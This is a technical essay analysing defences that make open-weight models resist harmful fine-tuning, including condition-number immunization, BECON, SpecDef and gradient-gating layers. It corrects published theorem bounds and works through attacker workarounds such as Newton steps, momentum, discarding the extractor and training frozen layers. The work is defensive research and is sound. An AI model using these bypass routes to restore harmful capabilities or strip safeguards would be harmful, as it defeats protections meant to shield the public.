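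Read literally, the claim by Zheng and colleagues is only that no θ can maximize one condition number and minimize the other. This is true of every pair of data sets with at least two inputs, whatever the angles, because κ on the harmful task has no maximum. A defender who ignores the benign task can make it as large as they like. The literal claim therefore doesn't distinguish aligned singular vectors from others. If the claim means that aligned singular vectors rule out immunization, the third row is a counterexample.

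The last row swaps the roles of the two tasks in the third row. The angles and κ(G) stay the same, but the defender can gain nothing, because any θ that pushes κ on the harmful task above 100 also pushes κ on the pre-training task above 2. With two inputs and aligned singular vectors, the largest F is (κ(Kₚ)/κ(Kₕ))² if κ(Kₚ) is larger than κ(Kₕ), and 1 otherwise. In the third row, it is 50² = 2,500.

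With three or more inputs, the angles and both condition numbers don't determine the largest F. Let Kₚ = diag(100, 2, 1) and Kₕ = diag(100, 50, 1). The singular vectors are the same and in the same order, and κ is 100 for both, just as for two identical data sets. But the harmful inputs vary 25 times as much as the pre-training inputs along the middle direction, and equally along the other two. So κ(G) = 25, and a defender can raise κ on the harmful task from 100 to 2,500. For two identical data sets, the largest F would be 1.

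Angles matter because they change the variance ratios. If the two data sets are identical, with covariance diag(100, 1), the largest F is 1. Rotating the harmful data set by 10 degrees raises it to about 22, by 45 degrees to about 2,600, and by 90 degrees to 10,000, which is the second row of the table. The effect is this large because the inputs have a hundred times as much variance in one direction as in the other. If the pre-training inputs varied equally in all directions, rotating the harmful inputs would make no difference, and F could not exceed 1 at any angle.

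More generally, F cannot exceed the square of κ(Kₚ). This follows from the limit, because κ(G) is at most κ(Kₚ)·κ(Kₕ). A defender whose pre-training data are already easy to learn from can therefore achieve only a limited increase. With κ(Kₚ) = 3, for example, the increase is at most ninefold for any choice of θ and any harmful data set.

Real data often have directions in which the inputs don't vary, so the covariance is not positive definite. In pictures of handwritten digits, some corner pixels are black in every image. The effect on immunization depends on which task lacks the variation. If Kₚ = diag(1, 0) and Kₕ = diag(1, 1), then as the defender shrinks the second input, κ on the harmful task grows without limit, while κ on the pre-training task stays at 1 because κ ignores zero singular values. If instead the harmful inputs vary in only one direction, their Hessian has a single non-zero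 singular value for every invertible θ, so κ on the harmful task is always 1 and the definition of immunization cannot be satisfied.

### A fixed distance between two data sets

The logarithm of κ(G) is the Hilbert metric, a known measure of distance between covariance matrices. *Geometric statistics with subspace structure preservation for SPD matrices* (2024) gives the formula and notes that the distance is affine-invariant, so applying the same θ to both matrices leaves it unchanged. It also describes how to compute the distance efficiently from the largest and smallest variance ratios. *Differential geometry with extreme eigenvalues in the positive semidefinite cone* (2023) adds that the distance does not depend on the overall scale of either matrix, so proportional covariances are at distance zero, and that it otherwise behaves like an ordinary distance.

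In this geometry, log κ of a Hessian is its distance from the identity matrix, which corresponds to a perfectly round bowl. The defender wants the pre-training Hessian close to the identity and the harmful Hessian far from it. Changing θ moves both Hessians but leaves the distance between them unchanged. By the triangle inequality, the harmful Hessian's distance from the identity can exceed the pre-training Hessian's by at most the distance between the two. This is the limit derived above, in logarithmic form.

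The triangle inequality also limits the effect of a mismatch between the attacker's data and the harmful data the defender used. Suppose that, in every direction, the variance of the attacker's inputs is between half and twice what the defender assumed. The variance ratios between the two harmful data sets then differ by at most a factor of 4, so the attacker's κ is at least a quarter of the value the defender calculated. In the example with θ = diag(0.1, 10), where the defender calculated 5,000, the attacker's κ is at least 1,250. By the same reasoning, if benign users' data are similarly close to the pre-training data, their κ is at most four times that of the pre-training task.

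This protection weakens as the data sets become less alike. If the attacker's inputs had covariance diag(10,000, 1) instead of diag(2, 1), the same θ would turn it into diag(100, 100), and the attacker's loss would be a perfectly round bowl. A defender who can list several plausible harmful data sets can compute κ for each before release, but the limit gives no guarantee for a data set far from all of them.

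### What the linear setting leaves out

The limit applies to κ, not to the attacker's training time, as Nguyen and colleagues stress. Training time also depends on the labels, so the harmful task can become much slower than the benign one even where the limit rules out immunization. Suppose both tasks use the same inputs, which vary equally in two directions, and θ = diag(1, 0.1) turns both Hessians into the thin bowl. If the benign labels depend only on the first input and the harmful labels only on the second, training takes one step on the benign task and a few hundred on the harmful one. This doesn't meet the definition of immunization, because κ on the benign task has risen from 1 to 100. A defender who relies on this effect has to know which inputs the harmful labels depend on, and any other benign task whose labels depend on the second input will be just as slow.

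Where the limit allows immunization, the protection depends on the attacker using plain gradient descent. A Newton step avoids the slowdown by solving one system of linear equations. For the 79 inputs in the house-price data that Zheng and colleagues use in one experiment, this takes roughly 79³, or about 490,000, multiplications. Once the Hessian is available, about 79 gradient steps take as much work. A large κ only makes the solution somewhat less accurate. As a rule of thumb, at κ = 5,000 the solution loses three or four of the roughly sixteen digits that double-precision arithmetic carries.

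Smaller changes of method also reduce the effect. With momentum, where each step carries over part of the previous one, the number of steps on a bowl grows roughly with √κ instead of κ, so a 2,500-fold increase in κ means about 50 times as many steps. Zheng and colleagues also mention preconditioning, a standard technique for linear systems that lowers a matrix's condition number by multiplying it by another matrix. The defender uses θ to do the opposite, raising the condition number of the harmful task.

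The attacker also doesn't need to keep θ frozen, or to use it at all. In the open-weight setting that Rosati and colleagues describe, the attacker can change all the weights. An attacker who ignores θ and trains a linear model on the raw inputs faces κ(Kₕ), the baseline in the definition. In the example where κ on the harmful task rises from 2 to 5,000, this attacker can return to 2 without losing accuracy, because θ is invertible. An immunized linear extractor slows down only an attacker who has another reason to train on its features, and the theory doesn't include one.

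A real feature extractor usually has fewer features than inputs. If it is linear and has no redundant features, the limit κ(Hₕ) ≤ κ(G)·κ(Hₚ) still holds, but the defender has to check pre-training performance separately, because discarding inputs can worsen the best achievable loss. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that relying on linear extractors and linear probing limits their framework in practice, and they test non-linear networks by experiment. The argument from variance ratios doesn't apply to those networks, because it relies on the same matrix acting on both sets of inputs, and a non-linear extractor can treat harmful and benign inputs differently. An attacker also has more reason to train on a non-linear extractor's features, since a linear model on raw pixels is usually a poor substitute.

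## Theory for linear models: what the training algorithm guarantees

For a linear extractor, a defender who knows both covariance matrices can compute the best θ directly, by whitening the pre-training inputs and then stretching one feature. Zheng and colleagues train θ by gradient descent instead, a procedure they can also run on deep networks, where no such formula is available. They minimize a sum of three terms over θ and the last layer ω for the pre-training task:

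λₕ R_ill(Hₕ) + λₚ R_well(Hₚ) + L(ω, θ)

Here L is the ordinary loss on the pre-training task. The term R_ill is meant to raise κ on the harmful task, and R_well is meant to lower it on the pre-training task. The positive numbers λₕ and λₚ set their weights. The three terms correspond, in this order, to conditions (a), (b) and (c) of the definition.

Each regularizer, applied alone with a small enough step, changes κ in the intended direction. No such result exists for their sum, and for some pairs of tasks, minimizing the sum completely would make the harmful task easier.

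### The two regularizers

The obvious thing to put in the sum is κ itself, but κ jumps. The matrix diag(1, ε) has κ = 1/ε, which grows without limit as ε shrinks and then drops to 1 when ε reaches zero. Nenov, Haider and Balazs (2024), in *(Almost) Smooth Sailing*, wanted to lower the condition numbers of a network's weight matrices, so that noise in the inputs would disturb the outputs less. For a matrix S with d singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_d, they proposed

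R_well(S) = ½ σ₁² − (1/2d)(σ₁² + … + σ_d²)

R_well is half the gap between the largest squared singular value and the average squared singular value. For a nonzero matrix S, R_well is zero only if all d singular values are equal and positive. The matrix diag(1, 0) has κ = 1 but R_well = 0.25, so a defender can't bring R_well to zero by discarding a direction.

Zheng and colleagues built the counterpart from the smallest singular value. If k of the singular values are non-zero, then

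R_ill(S) = 1 / [(1/2k)(σ₁² + … + σ_k²) − ½ σ_k²]

The denominator of R_ill is half the gap between the average and the smallest squared singular values, leaving out zeros, so a wide gap makes R_ill small. For S = diag(4, 1), the squared singular values are 16 and 1, and their average is 8.5. So R_well is ½(16 − 8.5) = 3.75, and R_ill is 1/(½(8.5 − 1)), or about 0.27.

| S | κ(S) | R_well(S) | R_ill(S) |
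|---|---|---|---|
| diag(1, 1) | 1 | 0 | infinite |
| diag(2, 1) | 2 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| diag(4, 1) | 4 | 3.75 | 0.27 |
| diag(8, 2) | 4 | 15 | 0.07 |

The last two rows have the same κ but very different regularizer values. Doubling a matrix multiplies R_well by four and divides R_ill by four, but leaves κ unchanged. A defender can therefore make R_ill as small as they like by scaling θ up, without slowing an attacker who can choose the learning rate.

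Each regularizer has an inequality relating it to κ. Nenov and colleagues prove that κ is at most exp(d·R_well/σ_d²) for a matrix without zero singular values. For diag(4, 1), this bound is about 1,800, which is useless because the true κ is 4. For diag(1.1, 1), it is 1.11, very close to the true 1.1. The bound is therefore informative when κ is near 1, which is where the defender wants it to be for the pre-training task.

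The inequality for R_ill is part of Theorem 4.1 of Zheng and colleagues:

1/ln κ(S) ≤ σ₁² R_ill(S)

This inequality cannot establish that κ is large. The denominator of R_ill is less than σ₁²/2, so the right-hand side is more than 2, and the inequality implies at most that κ exceeds some number below √e (about 1.65). The defender has to compute κ on the harmful task to find out whether it has become large.

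### Algorithm 1, step by step

The algorithm takes the inputs and labels of the pre-training task, but only the inputs of the harmful task, since the harmful labels don't affect the Hessian. It proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the covariance matrices Kₚ and Kₕ.
2. Take one gradient step on the last layer ω to reduce the pre-training loss.
3. Compute the two Hessians, Hₚ = θᵀKₚθ and Hₕ = θᵀKₕθ.
4. Update the extractor by θ ← θ − η [∇L + λₚ Kₚ⁻¹ ∇R_well(Hₚ) + λₕ Kₕ⁻¹ ∇R_ill(Hₕ)], where every ∇ is a gradient with respect to θ.
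5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a chosen number of rounds, then release θ.

Step 4 departs from ordinary gradient descent by multiplying the gradient of each regularizer by an inverse covariance. To see why, take R_well. By Theorem 4.2, its gradient with respect to θ is

∇R_well(Hₚ) = 2KₚθM, with M = σ₁v₁v₁ᵀ − Hₚ/d

where σ₁ is the largest singular value of Hₚ and v₁ its direction. The formula requires that no other singular value equal σ₁. Multiplying by Kₚ⁻¹ cancels the Kₚ in front, so a step with R_well alone turns θ into θ(I − 2ηM), and the Hessian into (I − 2ηM)Hₚ(I − 2ηM). Since M has the same singular directions as Hₚ, the new Hessian keeps them too, and each singular value changes separately:

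σ₁ becomes σ₁ (1 − 2η(1 − 1/d)σ₁)²

σᵢ becomes σᵢ (1 + 2ησᵢ/d)² for every other i

If η is small, the largest singular value shrinks and all the others grow, so κ falls. For R_ill, the same cancellation makes the smallest singular value shrink and all the others grow. The formulas have the same form, with k in place of d and with η multiplied by R_ill².

Without the inverse covariance, the singular directions would also rotate, and there would be no such simple formula. A first-order calculation shows that a small enough step along the plain gradient would still move κ the right way. The inverse lets us calculate the effect of each step exactly, and it also keeps directions with little variance in the data from changing more slowly than the rest.

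Exact cancellation requires K to be invertible, but in practice it often isn't. Zheng and colleagues therefore add a small multiple of the identity matrix to K before inverting it, which makes the cancellation only approximate.

### Guarantees for one regularizer at a time

Theorem 4.1 also covers a gradient step on the matrix itself, S′ = S − η∇R_ill(S). If the smallest non-zero singular value is unique and

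0 < η < k / ((k − 1) R_ill(S)²)

then κ(S′) > κ(S). For diag(4, 1), the limit on η is about 28. A step of 2.8 gives diag(4.4, 0.9), and κ rises from 4 to 4.9. Nenov and colleagues had proved the corresponding result for R_well: if the largest singular value is unique, a small enough step strictly lowers κ.

The defender can't edit the Hessian directly, because it depends on the data as well as on θ. Theorem 4.3 therefore carries both results over to updates of θ:

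- If the largest singular value of Hₚ is unique, the update θ − η Kₚ⁻¹∇R_well(Hₚ) strictly lowers κ(Hₚ), for η below a stated bound.
- If the smallest non-zero singular value of Hₕ is unique, the update θ − η Kₕ⁻¹∇R_ill(Hₕ) strictly raises κ(Hₕ), again for η below a stated bound.

Both statements are true for small enough steps, but the printed bounds are wrong. Let Kₚ be the identity and θ = diag(2, 1), so that Hₚ = diag(4, 1) and κ = 4. The theorem allows any η below 0.5. At η = 0.1, Hₚ becomes diag(1.44, 1.21) and κ falls to 1.19, as it should. At η = 0.225, Hₚ becomes about diag(0.04, 1.5) and κ rises to 37.5, because the step shrinks the largest singular value so much that it becomes the smallest.

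The proof needs the second singular value to stay below the new value of the largest, but the printed bound only keeps it below the old value. The update formulas give a condition that does work:

η ≤ (√σ₁ − √σ₂) / (2(1 − 1/d)σ₁^(3/2) + (2/d)σ₂^(3/2))

In the example this is 1/9, or about 0.11. The bound for R_ill has a misplaced factor and divides by zero when Hₕ = diag(4, 1). For R_ill, any positive η below 1/(2(1 − 1/k)σ_k R_ill²) is safe, which for this matrix means up to about 14. With Kₕ equal to the identity, a step of 1.4 turns Hₕ into about diag(7.8, 0.81) and raises κ from 4 to 9.6. So the theorem still holds with smaller steps.

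Even with the corrected bounds, each guarantee covers only a single step. The safe step for R_well shrinks to zero as the two largest singular values approach each other, but Algorithm 1 keeps η fixed. In the example, a second step of 0.1 takes Hₚ from diag(1.44, 1.21) to about diag(1.06, 1.52), which raises κ back up from 1.19 to 1.44. This does little harm, since both values of κ are close to the ideal of 1.

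The more serious limitation for R_ill is that the theorem gives no rate. κ could go from 4 to 4.5, then 4.75, and increase at every step without ever reaching 5. For two inputs and R_ill alone, one can calculate that κ grows without limit under a small constant learning rate, but only about as fast as the cube root of the number of steps, because the gradient of R_ill shrinks as the matrix grows. Each further tenfold increase in κ therefore takes about a thousand times as many steps. The defender can avoid this slowdown by raising the learning rate during training, which the corrected bound permits.

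### The combined update

Algorithm 1 updates θ using both regularizers and the loss gradient at once. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees "may not linearly combine" and that balancing the two condition numbers requires properly chosen hyperparameters. If the two tasks use the same inputs, their condition numbers are always equal, so no choice of hyperparameters would help.

Following the guarantees can also lead training away from a solution that exists. For Kₚ = diag(100, 1) and Kₕ = diag(50, 1), the extractor θ = diag(0.1, 10) raises κ on the harmful task from 50 to 200 and leaves it at 100 on the pre-training task. If training starts from the identity, a step with R_ill stretches the first input and shrinks the second, which raises κ(Hₕ) above 50 as guaranteed. But κ(Hₚ) is exactly twice κ(Hₕ) for such extractors, so it rises above 100 and breaks condition (b). Steps with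 R_well lower both. A gradual path to diag(0.1, 10) through diagonal matrices would first have to lower κ(Hₕ) to 1, where R_ill is infinite, so a defender who insisted on raising κ(Hₕ) at every step could not follow it.

Step 4 is also not guaranteed to lower the objective, however small η is. It multiplies the gradients of the two regularizers by different matrices and leaves the loss gradient unchanged, so the update is not a gradient step on the objective.

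Suppose, though, that the defender could minimize the sum perfectly. In the same example, compare the extractor that immunizes the model with a scaled-up whitening extractor:

| θ | κ(Hₚ) | κ(Hₕ) | R_well(Hₚ) | R_ill(Hₕ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| diag(0.1, 10) | 100 | 200 | about 2,500 | 0.0004 |
| diag(1, 10) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.0005 |

Both extractors are invertible, so the lowest achievable pre-training loss is the same. With equal weights, the regularizers total about 2,500 for diag(0.1, 10), which immunizes the model, and 0.0005 for the whitening extractor, which cuts the harmful κ from 50 to 2. Rescaling diag(0.1, 10) can lower its total only to about 2. Scaling up the whitening extractor brings its total arbitrarily close to zero for any positive λₚ and λₕ.

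The example is typical of the linear case with invertible covariances. Since neither regularizer can be negative, the sum can't go below the lowest pre-training loss, and scaled-up whitening approaches that value unless the two covariances are proportional. In every sequence of extractors that approaches it, κ(Hₚ) tends to 1 and κ(Hₕ) tends to κ(G), its value after whitening. This limit gives the best possible relative immunization ratio, but it meets condition (a) only if κ(G) is much larger than κ(Kₕ). The objective therefore fits the ratio better than the definition. A defender who wants to meet the definition could instead maximize κ(Hₕ) while requiring only that κ(Hₚ) not exceed κ(Kₚ).

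In practice, training stops long before any such limit, and where it stops depends on the tuning. Zheng and colleagues first choose λₚ and λₕ so that the two regularizers have gradients of similar size, then search over nearby multiples. For the house-price data, they use 100 and 10,000,000. They decide when to stop based on the relative immunization ratio and the test accuracy. For linear models, they also replace plain gradient descent with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each entry of the gradient separately, and Theorem 4.3 doesn't apply to Adam's updates. Immunization did raise κ on the harmful task on average in these experiments, but the theorems don't imply that it would. The defender can check conditions (a) and (b) directly by computing both condition numbers from the finished θ.

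## Theory for deep networks: curvature, gradient size and poor minima

A defender who has computed κ on the harmful task knows how thin the attacker's bowl is, but not where in the bowl the attacker starts. Take the loss ½(w₁² + 0.0001·w₂²), with κ = 10,000, and two starting points where the loss is about 0.5:

| Start | Size of the gradient | Steps to a loss of 0.005, at a learning rate of 1 |
|---|---|---|
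| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0.001, 100) | about 0.01 | about 23,000 |

Starting from (1, 0), all of the error is along the steep direction, as in the one-step cases above. Starting from (0.001, 100), nearly all of it is along the shallow direction, but the attacker still can't use a constant learning rate above 2 because of the small error along w₁.

The gradient is a hundred times smaller at the slow start, so its size distinguishes two cases that have the same κ. Two groups have built theories for deep networks on this kind of observation, but they disagree about whether a flat or a steep harmful loss is better for the defender.

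### A bound with gradient sizes in it

Nguyen and colleagues assume that the curvature of the harmful loss lies between two positive numbers, σmin and σmax, in every direction and at every point, and that the loss has a global minimum. The attacker runs gradient descent with a constant learning rate η below 2/σmax, the range in which every step lowers the loss. Write Δₜ for the gap between the loss after t steps and the lowest possible loss, and gₜ for the gradient at that point. If κ is above 2 and η is at least 1/(κσmax), their Theorem 3.3 gives a lower bound on the gap, which in corrected form reads

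Δₜ ≥ (1 − 1/κ)³ᵗ Δ₀ − c [‖gₜ₋₁‖² + (1 − 1/κ)³ ‖gₜ₋₂‖² + … + (1 − 1/κ)³⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ ‖g₀‖²]

where c = (η − 1/(κσmax))(1 − 1/κ²). The first term shrinks slowly when κ is large. The second term subtracts something for every gradient the attacker meets on the way. For the bound to show that much of the harmful loss remains, κ has to be large and the gradients have to be small. The theorem also contains a similar bound for lower learning rates, and an upper bound that reduces to the familiar factor (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ at η = 1/σmax.

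The correction adds g₀, the gradient at the released weights, to the sums. The printed sums start one step later, which makes the bound false. For example, starting from (1, 0), the gradient is zero after the first step, so the printed formula implies that at least 0.4998 of the initial loss of 0.5 remains, when none does. With g₀ included, the bound can be proved by applying a one-step inequality repeatedly. The omission matters because g₀ is the gradient a defender can influence most directly.

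Under the same assumptions, g₀ even yields a certificate, by a short argument that Nguyen and colleagues do not make. A loss with positive curvature lies above its tangents, so one step lowers it by at most η‖g‖². The gradient also never grows from one step to the next while η is below 2/σmax. An attacker who wants to reduce the gap from Δ₀ to δ therefore needs more than

σmax (Δ₀ − δ) / (2‖g₀‖²)

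steps, whatever constant learning rate in that range they choose. For the slow start in the table this comes to about 2,450 steps, while the best constant learning rate takes about 11,500. For the fast start it comes to less than one step, which is no guarantee at all.

The formula also shows what is right about an objection to flat losses. Rosati and colleagues warn in their February paper on convergence rates that naively reducing curvature to flatten the landscape is unlikely to work, because lower curvature lets the attacker take larger steps. In a round bowl with a curvature of 0.0001, the gradient at (0, 100) is only 0.01, about the same as at the slow start, but σmax is also 0.0001, so the certificate is worthless.

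"Flat" has two meanings in this dispute. Nguyen and colleagues want small harmful gradients together with a large κ, while the warning is about low curvature in every direction. The objection doesn't apply when the gradient at the released weights is small but σmax is large, as at the slow start. Rosati and colleagues also do not rule out a subtler way of reducing curvature, based on how the singular vectors of the weight matrices align.

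### What BECON optimizes

Nguyen and colleagues' BECON algorithm addresses both aims during safety training. For the first, it simulates one step of fixed length ρ along the harmful gradient and penalizes the resulting drop in harmful loss. For small ρ the drop is about ρ‖g‖, so the penalty favours small gradients. With ρ = 0.1, the drop would be about 0.095 at the fast start in the table and 0.001 at the slow one. BECON gives the most weight to examples whose loss changes most under the simulated step.

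*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) describes a closely related method, which measures the harmful gradient before and after a simulated harmful step and adds a multiple of the difference to the gradient of the safety loss. If the simulated step is short, moving the weights against this difference reduces the size of the harmful gradient. On a straight slope the two gradients are equal, so the added term is zero even though the harmful loss is falling fast.

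The second aim, a large κ, is harder to pursue in a large model because the Hessian of a model with a billion weights has 10¹⁸ entries. BECON divides a batch of harmful examples into K groups and computes the average gradient of each. It uses these gradients to estimate the Gauss–Newton matrix, a standard approximation of the Hessian. Up to a constant, the largest squared gradient norm among the groups is a lower bound on the estimate's largest singular value, and the smallest squared norm is an upper bound on its smallest non-zero singular value. The second bound requires that no group's gradient be a linear combination of the others, which nearly always holds when there are far more weights than groups. BECON raises the largest squared norm and lowers the smallest, which increases the ratio between them.

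This ratio may be far from the κ of the full Hessian, since eight groups give at most eight non-zero singular values. The estimates of κ that Zheng and colleagues make from 100 examples at a time may also be far from it. BECON's estimate is rougher than the theory behind it because it uses the actual harmful labels, while the Gauss–Newton identity requires labels that the model generates. With actual labels, the gradients vanish wherever the model fits the data, but the curvature may not. For example, the loss ½w² has zero gradient at its minimum but a curvature of 1.

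The two aims can also conflict. The gradient for the whole batch is the average of the group gradients. If one of four groups has a gradient of size 4 and the others have gradients near zero, the average has size about 1, so raising the largest group gradient tends to make the harmful loss steeper overall. The defender can achieve both aims if large group gradients point in opposing directions and cancel. Otherwise, the outcome depends on how the defender weights the terms.

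### Where positive curvature fails

Deep networks do not meet the assumption that the loss has positive curvature everywhere. The two-weight model from the discussion of hitting time, f(x) = abx, is an example. Suppose the attacker's only input is x = 1 and the desired output is 1, so the loss is ½(ab − 1)². The loss has a saddle at a = b = 0, where it curves upwards if a and b move in opposite directions and downwards if they move together.

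Suppose the defender releases the model at (0.01, 0.01), where the harmful output is almost zero, the loss is about 0.5 and the gradient's size is about 0.014. If the curvature were positive everywhere, an attacker with a learning rate of 0.1 would need about 25,000 steps to bring the output to 0.99. The attacker actually needs only 69, because the gradient first grows almost fortyfold instead of shrinking. It grows because each early step multiplies both weights by about 1.1.

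Starting at an even flatter point gives the defender little extra protection. At (0.001, 0.001), the gradient is ten times smaller, but the attacker needs only about 24 more steps. In a convex bowl with a fixed σmax, the certificate grows with the inverse square of the gradient's size, while near a saddle the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of its inverse. A small gradient on the harmful task at release therefore doesn't show on its own that a deep network will resist fine-tuning.

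In their paper on information content, Rosati and colleagues give a condition for fast fine-tuning that does not require positive curvature. It uses the matrix K = JJᵀ, where J holds the derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights. K describes how strongly the outputs respond to changes in the weights. Suppose the loss is the squared error, some setting of the weights fits the data exactly, and the response stays at or above some λ > 0 in the direction of the remaining error throughout training. Then gradient descent at a rate of 1/σmax needs at most about

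(σmax / λ) · ln(Δ₀ / δ)

steps to reduce the gap from Δ₀ to δ, where σmax is now a bound on the size of the curvature. The ratio σmax/λ takes the place of κ. If it is small, the model is easy to fine-tune, so a defender who wants to slow plain gradient descent has to make it large.

The converse does not hold, because this is again an upper bound on the number of steps. For f(x) = abx with x = 1, K is the number a² + b². If a and b both start at 0.01, the attack raises K about ten-thousandfold, from 0.0002 to about 2. Rosati and colleagues therefore caution that the value of K at release does not control what happens once the features change.

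### Three ways to delay convergence

The February paper by Rosati and colleagues starts from known results about how many steps optimizers need. For a convex loss with no curvature above σmax, Nesterov's accelerated method, a refined form of momentum, gets within ε of the lowest loss in about

√(2σmax D² / ε)

steps, where D is the distance from the starting weights to the optimum. For gradient descent on a non-convex loss, the corresponding count for reaching a gradient of size ε is (σmax D / ε)². Rosati and colleagues derive three options for the defender from these results.

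One option is to put the model in a poor local minimum, a point where the harmful loss is high and every small step raises it. They reject this option because finding such minima is computationally intractable, methods that add random noise to each step can escape from them, and studies of deep networks based on random matrices suggest that they are rare.

A second option is to increase D. Rosati and colleagues consider this unpromising because the weights of a pre-trained model are already close to good solutions for most tasks, and earlier methods that tried to push the weights away from harmful solutions did not work. *Safety Anchor* (2026) gives further evidence from a stress test in which a model regained harmful capabilities even though a constraint kept its weights within a distance of 1 from where they started. Ordinary benign training moved them by more than 2. The harmful score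 rose between steps 60 and 600 while the distance hardly changed. Many different settings of the weights produce the same behaviour, so the optimizer found a harmful one nearby.

That leaves the third option, raising σmax. A steeper direction anywhere in the model forces the attacker to lower the learning rate for all the weights they train alongside it.

Both counts are upper bounds, like the bound with κ. Rosati and colleagues add that no method using only gradients has a better rate than the accelerated method, but this applies to the hardest loss in a class, not to every loss. They also leave adaptive optimizers such as Adam out of their main analysis, because the known rates for those are worse and still depend on σmax. But an optimizer with a worse guarantee is not necessarily slower in practice.

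### Steepness from a weight matrix

To raise σmax, a defender needs some part of the model that controls it. Theorem 3 of Rosati and colleagues identifies the weight matrices. The Hessian of a network consists of blocks, one for each pair of layers, and its largest singular value is at least as large as that of any block. Where a block is a product ABC of three matrices, with the weight matrix B in the middle, the theorem gives

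σ₁(Hessian) ≥ σᵣ(A) · σ₁(B) · σₛ(C) · cos θ₁ · cos θ₂

σ₁ is the largest singular value of a matrix, and σᵣ(A) and σₛ(C) are singular values of A and C. The indices r and s can be chosen to maximize the bound. The angles θ₁ and θ₂ measure how well the main directions of neighbouring factors line up. In a network with three layers, the block for the first and third layers contains the weights of the second. If the defender multiplies that layer's largest singular value by 100 and the other factors stay the same, the guaranteed curvature also rises 100-fold. If an angle is 90 degrees, the bound is zero and guarantees no curvature, so Rosati and colleagues advise selecting more layers or more singular values where the alignment is poor.

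The defender can scale up a layer without ruining the model by compensating elsewhere in the network so that the outputs stay the same. For example, f(x) = abx is the same function when (a, b) is (1, 1) as when it is (100, 0.01). When the model fits its data exactly at x = 1, the Hessian has singular values a² + b² and 0, so the top curvature is 2 at (1, 1) and about 10,000 at (100, 0.01). The condition number κ does not reflect this change, since it excludes the zero singular value and is therefore 1 in both cases.

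In a second result from the paper on information content, Rosati and colleagues show how gradient descent behaves after such a change. If one multiplies some weights by α and divides others by α without changing the function, gradient descent proceeds as if it were still training the original weights, but with the first group's learning rate divided by α² and the second group's multiplied by α². At (100, 0.01), a barely changes during training, and b's learning rate is effectively 10,000 times as high.

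This alone is no obstacle to an attacker who can choose the learning rate. Suppose the desired output changes from 1 to 2. From (1, 1), one step at a rate of about 0.41 reaches it. From (100, 0.01), the same rate sends the output far past the target, but a rate of 0.0001 reaches it in one step by changing b to 0.02. In the formula for the accelerated method, the higher curvature is offset by the shorter distance to the nearest solution, which falls from about 0.59 to 0.01, so σmax D² hardly changes.

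The defence begins to work when the model has other weights to train. For example, suppose a model has the outputs a₁b₁x₁ and a₂b₂x₂, with all four weights and both inputs equal to 1, and the attacker wants the outputs 1.01 and 2. At a learning rate of 0.1, the second output comes within 1% of its target in ten steps. If the defender first replaces (a₁, b₁) with (100, 0.01), the first output diverges even at a rate of 0.001. At 0.0001 the first output reaches its target in one step, but the second needs about 11,500 steps. The ratio σmax/λ has risen from 2 to about 5,000 because the defender made only the first output extremely sensitive.

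### SpecDef

SpecDef, short for spectral deformation, applies this change to the weight matrices of a real network. As Rosati and colleagues describe it, the defender

1. selects some layers, for instance at random;
2. computes the singular value decomposition of each one;
3. multiplies its k largest singular values by a large number α;
4. inserts an extra layer next to it that divides the same directions by α again.

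With some activation functions, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, doubling the input doubles the output. In networks that use these functions, an existing neighbouring layer can absorb the correction. Most current language models use other activation functions, so they need the inserted layers. The procedure involves no training or data, and takes less than 15 seconds on ten layers of GPT-OSS-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight language models.

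If α is large enough, rounding stops training that would otherwise only be slow. In the example with two outputs, a learning rate of 0.0001 changes a₂ from 1 to 1.0001 in the first step. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which is common in training, has no number between 1 and about 1.008, so the result rounds back to 1 and the weight never changes. In 32-bit arithmetic the update is not lost, and the attacker needs the 11,500 steps. Rosati and colleagues rely on such rounding when they aim for learning rates so low that updates become "numerically ineffective".

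SpecDef provides stability, because it keeps the model's outputs the same apart from rounding, but it does not provide trainability. The steep direction limits the learning rate for everyone whose data reach it, so a benign user who wants the second output to be 2 needs the same 11,500 steps as the attacker. Rosati and colleagues state that they consider only control of the convergence rate for all data distributions at once. Such control could satisfy the four conditions of 2024, under which trainability is optional, but not a definition that requires it. Rosati and colleagues also prove that an attacker with enough knowledge can restore fast convergence with effort that grows linearly with the size of the model.

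### Slowing the harmful task alone

For a steep direction to slow only the attacker, harmful inputs must use it and benign inputs must not. In the example, the curvature that (100, 0.01) creates is proportional to the square of x₁. A benign user whose inputs all have x₁ = 0 can still train at a learning rate of 0.1 and finish in ten steps, while an attacker whose inputs have x₁ = 1 still needs thousands. The separation has to be very clean, because at x₁ = 0.1 the benign user already faces a curvature of about 100, which limits the learning rate to about 0.02.

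Rosati and colleagues also cite another of their 2026 papers, *Distribution-specific curvature control with finite-sample guarantees for open-weight safety*, whose title names this goal. They describe it and the SpecDef paper as work on curvature changes that preserve the model's function, with convergence guarantees under specified assumptions about the attack. Finite samples are a practical difficulty because a defender must infer from limited examples of each kind of input which directions are present in the harmful data but not in the benign data. Because curvature grows with the square of the input, a direction that looks unused in a small benign sample can still slow down benign users whose data contain it.

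Curvature helps even less when the two tasks share their inputs and differ only in the labels. For a squared-error loss, the Hessian is JᵀJ plus a second part that depends on the remaining errors. JᵀJ does not contain the labels, so it is the same for both tasks. Only the second part can differ, and it vanishes as the model fits the data. In linear probing, the whole Hessian is the same for both tasks.

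The gradient, by contrast, depends directly on the labels, because it is Jᵀ times the errors. In the earlier model with two outputs, suppose the first pair of weights is at (1, 1) and the second is at (0.01, 0.01). A benign task that changes the first output starts with a large gradient, while a harmful task that needs the second output starts with a gradient of about 0.014 on the same inputs. Small harmful gradients can therefore separate tasks that curvature cannot, although in this example the separation lasts only about 70 steps.

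*Gradient Immunity* (2026) adds a cubic layer after the last block of a language model so that the input determines which examples can train the model. Harmful examples fall near or below a threshold, and safe ones mostly fall above it. The slope of z³ is 3z², which is 3 at z = 1 but only 0.0003 at z = 0.01, so the layer can pass back a normal gradient for one example and almost none for another. The separation survived continued training on safe data, but that test updated only the last five blocks and kept an added adapter frozen, and someone who downloads the weights can train the frozen parts too.

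### Traps

*Model Immunization by Trapping Harmful Finetuning* returns to the option that Rosati and colleagues discarded. It argues that a badly conditioned loss does not guarantee that the protection will last as fine-tuning proceeds. It proposes instead to trap fine-tuning at a minimum where the harmful loss is still high.

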